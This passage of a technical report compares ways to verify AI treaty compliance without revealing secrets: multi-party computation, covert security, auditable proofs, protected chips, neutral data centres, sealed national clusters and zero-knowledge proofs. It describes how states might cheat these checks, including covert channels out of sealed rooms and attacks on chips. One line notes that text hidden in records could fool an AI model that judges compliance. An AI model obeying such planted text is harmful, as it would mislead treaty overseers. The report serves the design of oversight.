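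When the operators repeat a check, they also have to ask the same question. Suppose the cap is 100 and C has used 25 units, sees a "yes" and quits. C now knows that A and B together used at most 75. If A and B repeat the check without C against a cap of 60, the answer is "no" because they used 68, and C learns that they used between 61 and 75. The operators can prevent this by keeping C's committed figure in the computation and using the original cap, which they can do if enough of them hold shares of that figure.

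Rivinius and colleagues give the example of an auction, where a cheat could watch how others bid in an aborted round and change its own bids in the next. In a treaty, commitments prevent this by fixing every figure before the first attempt. Restarting also takes time, because the operators may have to prepare new triples whenever the membership changes.

### When a chance of being caught is enough

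An operator that sends wrong values hopes to learn a secret or change the verdict. Protocols against malicious operators catch this almost every time. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced more efficient protocols for covert operators. These protocols were meant for business, political and diplomatic settings, where being caught is embarrassing. They guarantee that honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε, called the deterrence factor.

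Their two-party protocol applies cut-and-choose to ℓ copies of a garbled circuit, leaving one unopened, and splits each input digit into *m* random pieces. The deterrence factor is

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−*m*)).

With three copies and three pieces, ε is ⅔ × ¾ = ½. With ten of each, it is about 0.9.

Aumann and Lindell give several versions of the guarantee. In the strongest, a cheating state that is caught learns nothing. In a weaker one, it learns the other side's secrets even if it is caught, which greatly weakens deterrence. Suppose a state gains *G* from learning the secrets, loses *L* if caught, and is caught with probability ε. Its expected gain from cheating is (1 − ε)*G* − ε*L* under the strongest version and *G* − ε*L* under the weaker one.

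| Value of the secret (*G*) | Cost of being caught (*L*) | ε | Expected gain, caught cheat learns nothing | Expected gain, caught cheat keeps the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.5 | −15 | −10 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.9 | −35 | −26 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.5 | +30 | +80 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.9 | −26 | +64 |

Under the strongest version, the chance of catching a cheater, ε, must exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*) to deter cheating, where *G* is the secret's value to the state and *L* is its loss from the penalty. That threshold is 20% for the less valuable secret and 71% for the more valuable one. Under the weaker version, no chance of being caught deters a state if *G* is greater than *L*.

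Covert security therefore suits only some treaty checks. It could be enough for compute totals, where the secrets are worth little, but those checks take so few multiplications that full protection against malicious operators is practical anyway. It would save the most work in secret evaluations of a model, but the weights are an input there, and a rival may value them enough to accept any penalty that other governments would impose. Covert security fits best in intermediate cases, such as screening samples of text, provided that a cheater who is caught learns nothing secret.

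The expected penalty for cheating also depends on whether others believe the accusation. Cankaya notes that deterrence weakens if a state can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction. If three out of four accusations end that way, the average penalty falls from 40 to 10. In the first row of the table, the expected loss from cheating then falls from 15 to zero, and the state has no reason to comply.

In the basic covert model, an honest party that detects cheating cannot prove it to anyone else. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) credits Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi with a 2012 version that gives the honest party a proof of cheating that outsiders can check. Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin, in *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, give a general way to turn protocols for semi-honest parties into covert ones that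 produce such proofs. Between states, a checkable proof matters more than a somewhat higher detection probability ε, since the accuser will usually be a rival whose word counts for little.

### Proving the verdict to outsiders

A state that dislikes a verdict may later say that the operators got it wrong. Other treaty members took no part in the computation, so they need evidence they can check themselves. Baum, Damgård and Orlandi (2014), in *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation*, extend the SPDZ protocol to provide such evidence. Anyone with the record of the run can confirm that the output is correct, even if every operator was corrupt.

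The method relies on commitments that outsiders can combine the same way the operators combine shares. In the earlier multiplication, the operators opened the differences 1 and 4 and turned their shares of 5, 3 and 15 into shares of 42. An outsider can do the same arithmetic on the commitments to 5, 3 and 15, which gives a commitment to the product without revealing it. Repeating this for the whole calculation gives the outsider a commitment to the verdict, which they can check against the announced verdict. The stage that uses the secrets takes about twice as much work as in SPDZ. *Efficient, UC-secure and Publicly Auditable MPC from OLE & VOLE-in-the-head*, a preprint by Baum and Zok (2026), replaces the public-key mathematics behind these commitments with hash functions.

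An auditor of the 2014 protocol has to process a record that grows with the length of the computation. *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs* (Ozdemir and Boneh, 2022) instead uses a zk-SNARK, a much shorter zero-knowledge proof that is typically a few kilobytes long and takes tens of milliseconds to check. Parties that each hold part of the secret run the proof-writing program as a joint computation to produce one proof together.

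Writing a proof and computing on shares each multiply the work by thousands, but the two slowdowns don't compound when parties write a proof jointly. Most of the proof-writing consists of adding secrets and multiplying them by public numbers, which each party can do on its own shares. Over a 3-gigabit link, the joint proof took about as long as an ordinary one if most of the parties were honest, and about twice as long if all but one might cheat.

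In one of their examples, three banks prove that a customer's 2,900 transactions add up to more than some threshold, which takes about 165 seconds. Each transaction requires about 364 constraints, the basic steps of such a proof, about 300 of which check a hash. A treaty's list of 4,000 figures would need about 1.46 million constraints and, at the same speed, just under four minutes. The estimate assumes the Poseidon hash function, which is designed for these proofs, so the states would have to choose it when they first commit to their records. The fastest of these proofs also depend on public parameters made from a secret number that somebody must destroy, as do some of the polynomial commitments described earlier.

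Both methods prove that the announced verdict is what the agreed function gives for the committed figures. They don't show that the figures are true, and they don't keep the secrets safe if all the operators collude. Any party can also block a joint proof by refusing to take part. The treaty should therefore require a proof of the verdict on the committed figures, whether it is yes or no. If the operators could prove only a "yes", a missing proof could mean either a breach or a refusal.

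The states also have to agree on which commitments are genuine. Each operator can sign the commitments, the verdict and the proof, and post them to a record that no single government controls. Allen and colleagues describe resistance to censorship as one of the main attractions of a blockchain. But blockchains don't hide data by themselves, so they should hold only material that reveals nothing, such as commitments, signatures and proofs.

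### Fault or fraud

A check can fail for different reasons, and Cankaya lists a covert attempt at evasion, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, and evaluation software that misjudges an unusual case. He warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the checking side treated every bug as a violation, and cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as an example of escalating on ambiguous signs. He wants testing before deployment to find the typical false alarms, and an agreed series of increasingly intrusive disclosures that always ends by establishing whether the failure was an error or deliberate. He asks experts what the detailed procedure should be.

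Testing would give the parties an expected rate of innocent faults to compare with each state's record. If an honest state's run fails 2% of the time, the chance of at least two failures in 20 quarterly runs is about 6%, and the chance of at least three is 0.7%. A third failure in five years would therefore justify a close look even if each one had a plausible excuse. The calculation assumes that faults are independent, which would not be true if a faulty meter were left in place.

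Repeating a failed run is of limited help. If the second run succeeds, the parties still can't tell whether the first failed because of a temporary fault or because someone cheated and then stopped. They should keep the record of the first run whatever happens on the second.

When the parties look for the culprit, they can safely open unused triples, because these contain only random numbers. Opening a triple that the operators have already used would expose the secrets they multiplied with it, which is also how a dishonest dealer could learn those secrets.

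A sequence from a failed run to an inspection might look like this:

1. The operators save their signed messages and repeat the run once, with the same committed figures and fresh random numbers.
2. If it fails again, they use the posted commitments to find out which operator's messages were wrong or missing. That operator moves to spare equipment, or a reserve operator takes its place.
3. If every operator followed the protocol but a state's entry doesn't match its commitment, the state has a few days to find the right data. A clerical error should leave an original record that does match.
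4. If the mismatch remains, the state opens part of its commitment, such as one site's figures for one week, to a small team from countries that both sides accept. The team compares them with the meter and its seals.
5. If that doesn't explain the failure, or if the state refuses any earlier step, inspectors visit the site.

A verdict of "no" with a valid proof would skip the first three steps, since the computation has worked and the remaining question is what the state did. Without the intermediate disclosures, an honest state might have to choose between leaving a failure unexplained and letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. The disclosures also make it harder for a rival to get inside by spoiling a run to force an inspection. For the same reason, a failure that the operators trace to the accuser's own machine should never lead to an inspection of the other side.

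## Choosing between joint computation and its alternatives

Instead of using MPC, a treaty body could reach the same verdict by running the calculation on one protected chip, sending the records to a data centre that both sides guard, having each side's machines repeat the check inside the declaring state's building, or accepting a zero-knowledge proof from the declaring state. All four can handle larger computations than MPC. They differ mainly in which machines can read the secrets and what the two governments have to trust.

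### One protected chip

A protected chip (TEE) runs at nearly normal speed. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports a slowdown below 5% on Nvidia's protected H100. At 30 milliseconds per token, a model could write 300 answers of 500 tokens in a little over an hour, compared with 200 days or more on secret shares.

Trask and colleagues describe the pilot by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's secret questions. Each organisation published an invented version of its data so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real data. Both sides then read and signed the code, the chip proved which software it was running, and the two organisations sent it their data in encrypted form.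 The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Governments would need to reach the same kind of agreement for any of the methods in this section, and would probably take far longer.

The pilot tested cooperation between two organisations that were not trying to cheat each other. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally hide. The participants relied on services run by Nvidia and Microsoft to confirm that the chip was genuine.

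Commercial demand is the best reason to expect protected chips to improve. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs for AI services that run on them, so that the company cannot read its users' messages. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that a treaty inspector could check such a service much as a user's app does. But these companies are defending against a dishonest cloud operator, and they gain little by defending against a government that owns the building and can pressure the chip's manufacturer.

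Gloria Z finds the manufacturer's key the hardest weakness to accept. Anyone who holds it can sign a valid report for any program without having a chip. Owners can also attack the chips physically, and researchers published such attacks in 2025 and 2026. Broadly, the attacker taps the connection between a processor and its memory. The data there are encrypted, but if the same value always produces the same encrypted string, the attacker can see when a value repeats and may be able to work out a key from the pattern. Cameras and locked cages are a reasonable defence in a commercial data centre, but they don't help if the attacker employs the guards.

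Software outside the signed report can also undermine it. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design and found that settings missing from the report were a major source of weaknesses, because they can change what an approved program does. The report also covers only one program, so the owner could run a second, unreported one on the same chip. This matters if the treaty uses protected chips to measure computing as well as to calculate the verdict. By Gloria Z's figures, 1% of the capacity of 10,000 chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months.

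Large models need several chips. At one byte per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model just fits in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, but a trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 H100s. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues reported in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that Nvidia's protection did not yet extend across several chips and that Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation. Ansari repeated the point in April 2026 but relied on the 2025 report, so newer chips may already have the feature. He calls scale the central limitation of protected chips, because frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of chips at once, and he thinks the technology still needs research before it would be good enough for a treaty.

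### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues would deal with physical attacks by moving the chips out of either side's control. The declaring state would take its records to the neutral data centre described earlier, which both governments would inspect and guard. Nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed, and the centre would delete the records after testing them.

The centre is the most capable of the alternatives. A hundred H100s there could replay 300 segments of a training run in less than a day. The rival's test could be secret too, since neither government would control the machines that read it. The centre could also bring in a person to settle questions that no program can. Harack and colleagues suggest that an assessor could read the secret material and then accept isolation and limits on travel. The assessor might do the most sensitive work first and spend the rest of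 the posting on harmless cases, so that the secrets are out of date by the time the assessor goes home.

The centre cannot easily test a model that uses the live internet, because secrets could leak through the connection. Both sides also depend on the chips inside the centre. Harack and colleagues would use confidential computing there, so a manufacturer that had planted a flaw in the chips could exploit it if it could also get data past the guards.

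The host country could seize the building, as a government can seize an embassy. Harack and colleagues would therefore let each side wipe or destroy the machines without the other's consent. That protects the secrets but lets either side stop a verdict, as an operator can by aborting a joint computation. Having several centres in different countries would limit the damage, because the declaring state would still have its original records and could take them to another centre. It would also prevent any one host from extracting favours by threatening to close its own centre.

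Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but nobody has built such a centre. They say that securing it against the most capable attackers raises problems with no publicly known robust solution, and that having two rivals inspect everything makes those problems harder. They don't estimate the cost. The hundred chips might cost a few million dollars, and guarding and inspecting the building for years would probably cost much more. A government would also have to let its most valuable data leave the country. Many would refuse, and Cankaya refuses to let even encrypted data leave.

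### National machines that repeat the check

Cankaya's sealed room keeps the records in the declaring state and is the closest of the four alternatives to MPC in spirit. That state, the checking state and a third party each run a small cluster of computers in the room, and a result leaves only if all three agree.

A check starts when the checking state names some of the hashes it has collected. It sends this request through a one-way optical link, which has a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other. The declaring state supplies the records that match those hashes, and glass splitters copy them to all three clusters. Each cluster hashes the records, reruns the declared computation and tests the result against the treaty's rules.

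Large AI chips are too complicated for anyone to trust fully, so each cluster pairs a fast AI chip with a small, simple computer that holds the declared answer and gives the chip only the inputs. The AI chip might contain hidden flaws, but it cannot fake a matching answer because it never receives the declared one.

The result also leaves by a controlled route. A device belonging to the declaring state converts the light signal into electrical form, then sends out a new light signal at a batched or random time. This removes anything the checking state's cluster might have hidden in the light's brightness, colour or timing. A splitter returns a copy to that cluster, which can confirm that the declaring state hasn't altered the message.

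Neither government has to trust a chip that the other made. If the verdict is false, the checking state's own cluster must have agreed to it. MPC gives a similar assurance if every operator has to cooperate. The difference is in secrecy:

| What the cheat wants | MPC with three operators, all of them needed | Three clusters in a guarded room |
|---|---|---|
| To read the declaring state's secrets | Control of all three computers | Control of one foreign cluster, plus a way to get data out of the room |
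| To read the checking state's secret test | Control of all three computers | Control of the declaring state's own cluster, plus a way to get data out of the room |
| To get a false verdict accepted | Control of all three computers | Control of all three clusters |
| To block a verdict | Control of any one | Control of any one |

In MPC, the rival's computer holds only random-looking shares, whereas in Cankaya's room it holds the readable records, and only the walls, filters, jammers and guards keep them inside. As an illustration with invented probabilities, suppose the rival's machine is certainly hostile, and the rival also has a 10% chance of taking over the third party's machine and an independent 10% chance of taking over the declaring state's. In MPC, the rival then has a 1% chance of reading the secrets. In the guarded room, it only has to get the records out, so the room is as safe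 as MPC only if it prevents this at least 99% of the time.

A leak from the room would probably be slow, which protects large secrets better than small ones. A one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak over a hidden channel of one kilobit per second. But a machine that can read everything can choose what to send. At the same rate, twenty pages describing a new training method would take about eight minutes, and a 256-bit encryption key about a quarter of a second. Cankaya therefore wants much stricter protection for this room than for the rest of the data centre, where he thinks keeping hidden channels below kilobits per second is enough.

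A hostile cluster can also leak a secret bit by giving a wrong answer only when the bit is 1. The clusters then disagree, and the checking state learns the bit from the missing verdict. Cankaya proposes a fixed allowance for such faults, after which the parties investigate. In MPC, an operator that aborts usually has nothing to signal, because it hasn't read any secret data.

In return, Cankaya's design has two large advantages over MPC. It is much faster. Three clusters replaying 300 segments of 10¹⁹ FLOP each would need about 2,500 H100-hours in total at peak speed, or about a day on a hundred chips, while MPC would need more than two years. The clusters could also run an AI model that reads the records and judges whether someone used an approved model for a forbidden purpose, though text hidden in the records might fool it.

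The other advantage is that a replay can match the original exactly, so the parties don't have to tolerate small differences. Cankaya argues that an exact replay requires the declaring state to record only five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work between chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step. Only the last changes from moment to moment. He has reproduced the arithmetic of a small language model (4 billion parameters) in a program that imitates the original chips. The program is a proof of concept, and he doesn't yet know how much slower than real chips a version built for speed would be.

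The design works less well when the checking state also has secrets. The declaring state watches everything that enters the room, so a secret exam would have to arrive encrypted. To repeat the check, the declaring state's own cluster would then have to decrypt the exam inside a building that the declaring state owns. Leaving that cluster out would protect the exam, but the declaring state could no longer check for itself what the other clusters release.

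Nuclear arms control offers some precedent. An American system called CIVET analyses a warhead's radiation with jointly developed software on simple hardware and shows inspectors only a yes or no. But researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with very simple devices, so Cankaya gives each side its own machine. He wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to use parts already on sale so that states could install it in weeks or months. These are targets in a working draft, and nobody has built the room.

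### A proof from the declaring state

If the declaring state holds all the secrets, it can generate a zero-knowledge proof on its own computers. Only the proof leaves its building, no foreign machine enters, and the other governments don't have to trust anyone's chips. For a training total or a list of approved models, a single computer can generate the proof in minutes.

Proofs about large models take much longer to generate. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compare the published systems and run several of them. The best-documented system, zkLLM, takes 803 seconds on a single graphics card to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens correctly, and the proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes. A company has claimed 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which would be about 20 times faster per token, but the claim comes from a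 blog post without peer review, and the two tests used different hardware and settings.

Even the slower figure is good enough for sampling, and a state can run many proofs side by side because the chips don't wait for messages from abroad. Cankaya calculates that if a company with 200,000 chips set aside 100 of them, those 100 could generate about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof is valid, the checkers can be 95% sure that less than 0.028% of the company's answers broke the rule. He estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips. This assumes that the computation needed grows with the square root of the model's size, which the zkLLM team found only for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

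Fine-tuning steps take more computation to prove. Systems that prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model, take two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues also found that a card with 40 gigabytes did not have enough memory to prove one step for a 13-billion-parameter model, while a card with 80 took 327 seconds. Checking the proof took 14 to 31% as long as generating it, a larger share than usual.

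At a thousandfold slowdown, proving one segment of 10¹⁹ FLOP would take an H100 nearly four months, and proving 300 segments would occupy 1,000 chips for about five weeks. Proving full training would be slower, because all the weights change at every step and the state would have to commit to them again each time. Still, a large developer could spare 1,000 chips for five weeks, whereas MPC would remain impractical.

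Like MPC, proofs have difficulty with rounding because they use whole numbers, and nobody has yet reproduced a chip's exact floating-point arithmetic inside a proof at this scale. The usual proof systems also make the model's architecture public. Cankaya cites newer work that hides it, but only for convolutional networks, a type used mostly for images.

The table compares the methods for a 70-billion-parameter model. The times for the guarded sites assume that the parties have built them.

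| Method | Who must not fail | 300 replays of a model's output | 300 replays of training segments | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | Enough of the operators | About 10 hours, against semi-honest operators only (projected) | More than two years | In use elsewhere for small sums; untested at this size |
| Protected chip | The manufacturer, and whoever guards the chip | Minutes | Under a day on 100 chips, if protection covers them together | On sale; one small pilot |
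| Neutral data centre | The guards, the host and the chips | Minutes | Under a day on 100 chips | Proposed |
| Three national clusters | The sealed room | Minutes, or longer if a program imitates the chips | About a day on 100 chips | Working draft |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the program | About an hour and a half on 100 chips (projected) | Five weeks or more on 1,000 chips | Working for smaller models |

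### Splitting the keys to a chip

States can also combine these methods so that one makes up for another's weakness. For example, they can keep the speed of a protected chip but divide its keys among several governments.

Petrie and colleagues would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If somebody tampered with the case, a separate detection system would wipe the secrets on both the chip and the processor. A quorum of states could have the power to change the processor's rules or to approve large training runs. The processor might also stop the chip unless it received a software update about every three months.

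If this power is split so that five governments must all sign each update, each has a veto and can shut down a rival's data centres by not signing. Harack and colleagues add that each place where a key is stored becomes a target, because destroying one key would end all future licences. Requiring only three of the five signatures removes the veto but lets three governments act against the other two. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and designers have not settled what happens when a government doesn't respond.

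For a verdict, the most important key is the one that certifies a chip as genuine. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust across more keys. For instance, the states could accept a chip only if its manufacturer and inspectors from both sides had all signed its key. The manufacturer could then no longer certify a fake chip on its own. It could still build a hidden weakness into a real one, so the chip would need to be simple enough to inspect, or the result would need to be checked again on a chip from another source.

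### Joint computation inside protected chips

MPC operators can run their computers inside protected chips from different manufacturers. An attacker would then have to control enough operators and also break their chips. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 10% chance of controlling each of five operators and needed three to read the secrets, so the chance of a leak was 0.86%. If an attacker who controls an operator can break its chip half the time, the chance of getting each operator's shares falls to 5%, and the chance of a leak falls to 0.12%. The chips slow the computation very little. They can also sign a report that their program erased the old shares, which is better evidence of deletion than an operator's word.

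For totals and lists, the chips should supplement full protection against malicious operators, because that protection adds so little overhead. A chip that works properly runs only the agreed program, so a faster protocol that is safe only against semi-honest operators is enough as long as every chip works. With the same figures, however, the attacker would have a 23% chance of breaking at least one of the five chips, and in the simplest protocols one broken chip is enough to spoil the verdict. That risk might be acceptable for tests on large models, because almost all the fast systems assume semi-honest operators.

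The combination depends on the manufacturers being independent of one another. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, and Gloria Z thinks states are unlikely to accept manufacturers from only one country. At least one operator would need a chip from another country, or an old chip with no special protection, and the remaining operators would have to be too few to collude successfully without that operator.

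### Small joint checks beside large replays

A third combination divides the work by size. Guarded machines replay samples of the large computations, and MPC combines the small figures that result.

In the example of three states that used 41, 27 and 25 units against a cap of 100, a sealed room like Cankaya's in each state could replay some of the training and confirm that the state's logs are accurate. All three clusters in the room would know the state's total, but the room would release only a pass or fail and a commitment to the total. The three states would then enter their committed totals in the joint check described earlier, which takes a few seconds. Governments would not learn each other's figures, and each state's training records would stay within its borders.

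The rooms would check the training behind each total, and MPC would add the totals. With the rooms alone, either the rooms would have to release the three totals or the states would have to bring all their records to one place. MPC alone could add the totals, but checking the training behind them would take too much computation.

If a state refuses to have foreign clusters in its data centre, it could replace its room with zero-knowledge proofs for the sampled records, at the prices given above. The joint check would stay the same, because it uses only the commitments.

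### A decision procedure

The negotiators can choose a method for each check by asking four questions in order.

1. Whose secrets does the check involve? If one state holds them all, it can write a proof, and MPC is unnecessary unless the proof is too large. If two or more parties hold secrets that the others may not see, the choice is between MPC, a protected chip and a neutral data centre.
2. How large is the computation? MPC can handle totals, lists, chip inventories and a few hundred single passes through a model. Replays of training, long written answers and tasks with tools need ordinary chips in a guarded place, or, for one state's own records, a large budget for proofs.
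3. Who could collude, and who could compel them? For MPC, the parties list the coalitions they fear and look for operators outside them. For a protected chip, they ask whether either government could put pressure on the manufacturer. For a guarded site, they ask who employs the guards, and whether a leak would expose everything or only shares.
4. How soon do they need it? Protected chips are on sale now. Proofs and joint checks on short lists need programs that each side has written and tested, but no new hardware. Harack and colleagues think verification of computing in data centres could take a few years of serious effort, and chips with split keys would take longer still, because manufacturers have to design them and owners have to replace the old ones.

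For the checks in the earlier sections, the answers lead to these choices:

| Check | Who holds secrets | Size | First choice | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state's training total against a cap | That state | Small | Zero-knowledge proof | MPC with the state's figure as the only secret |
| A cap shared by several states | Each of them | Small | MPC | Neutral data centre |
| Chip inventory | The manufacturer and the government | Medium | MPC | Protected chip in a neutral place |
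| Secret multiple-choice exam | The inspector and the declaring state | Large | MPC with operators in one building | Neutral data centre |
| Secret exam with long answers | The inspector and the declaring state | Very large | Neutral data centre | Protected chips, for models of modest value |
| Replay of training | The declaring state | Very large | Three national clusters | Zero-knowledge proofs on a small sample |

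The fourth question can temporarily change the first choice. A government that needs a secret exam this year has no neutral data centre to use, so it might run the exam on a protected chip and limit it to questions and models whose exposure it could accept. It could still ask for commitments to all the records immediately. Cankaya separates recording from checking so that inspectors can go back to old records with better tools. If the parties finish a neutral data centre in three years, they could use it to replay this year's training, provided that the state has kept the original data and the parties chose a hash that the later method can handle.
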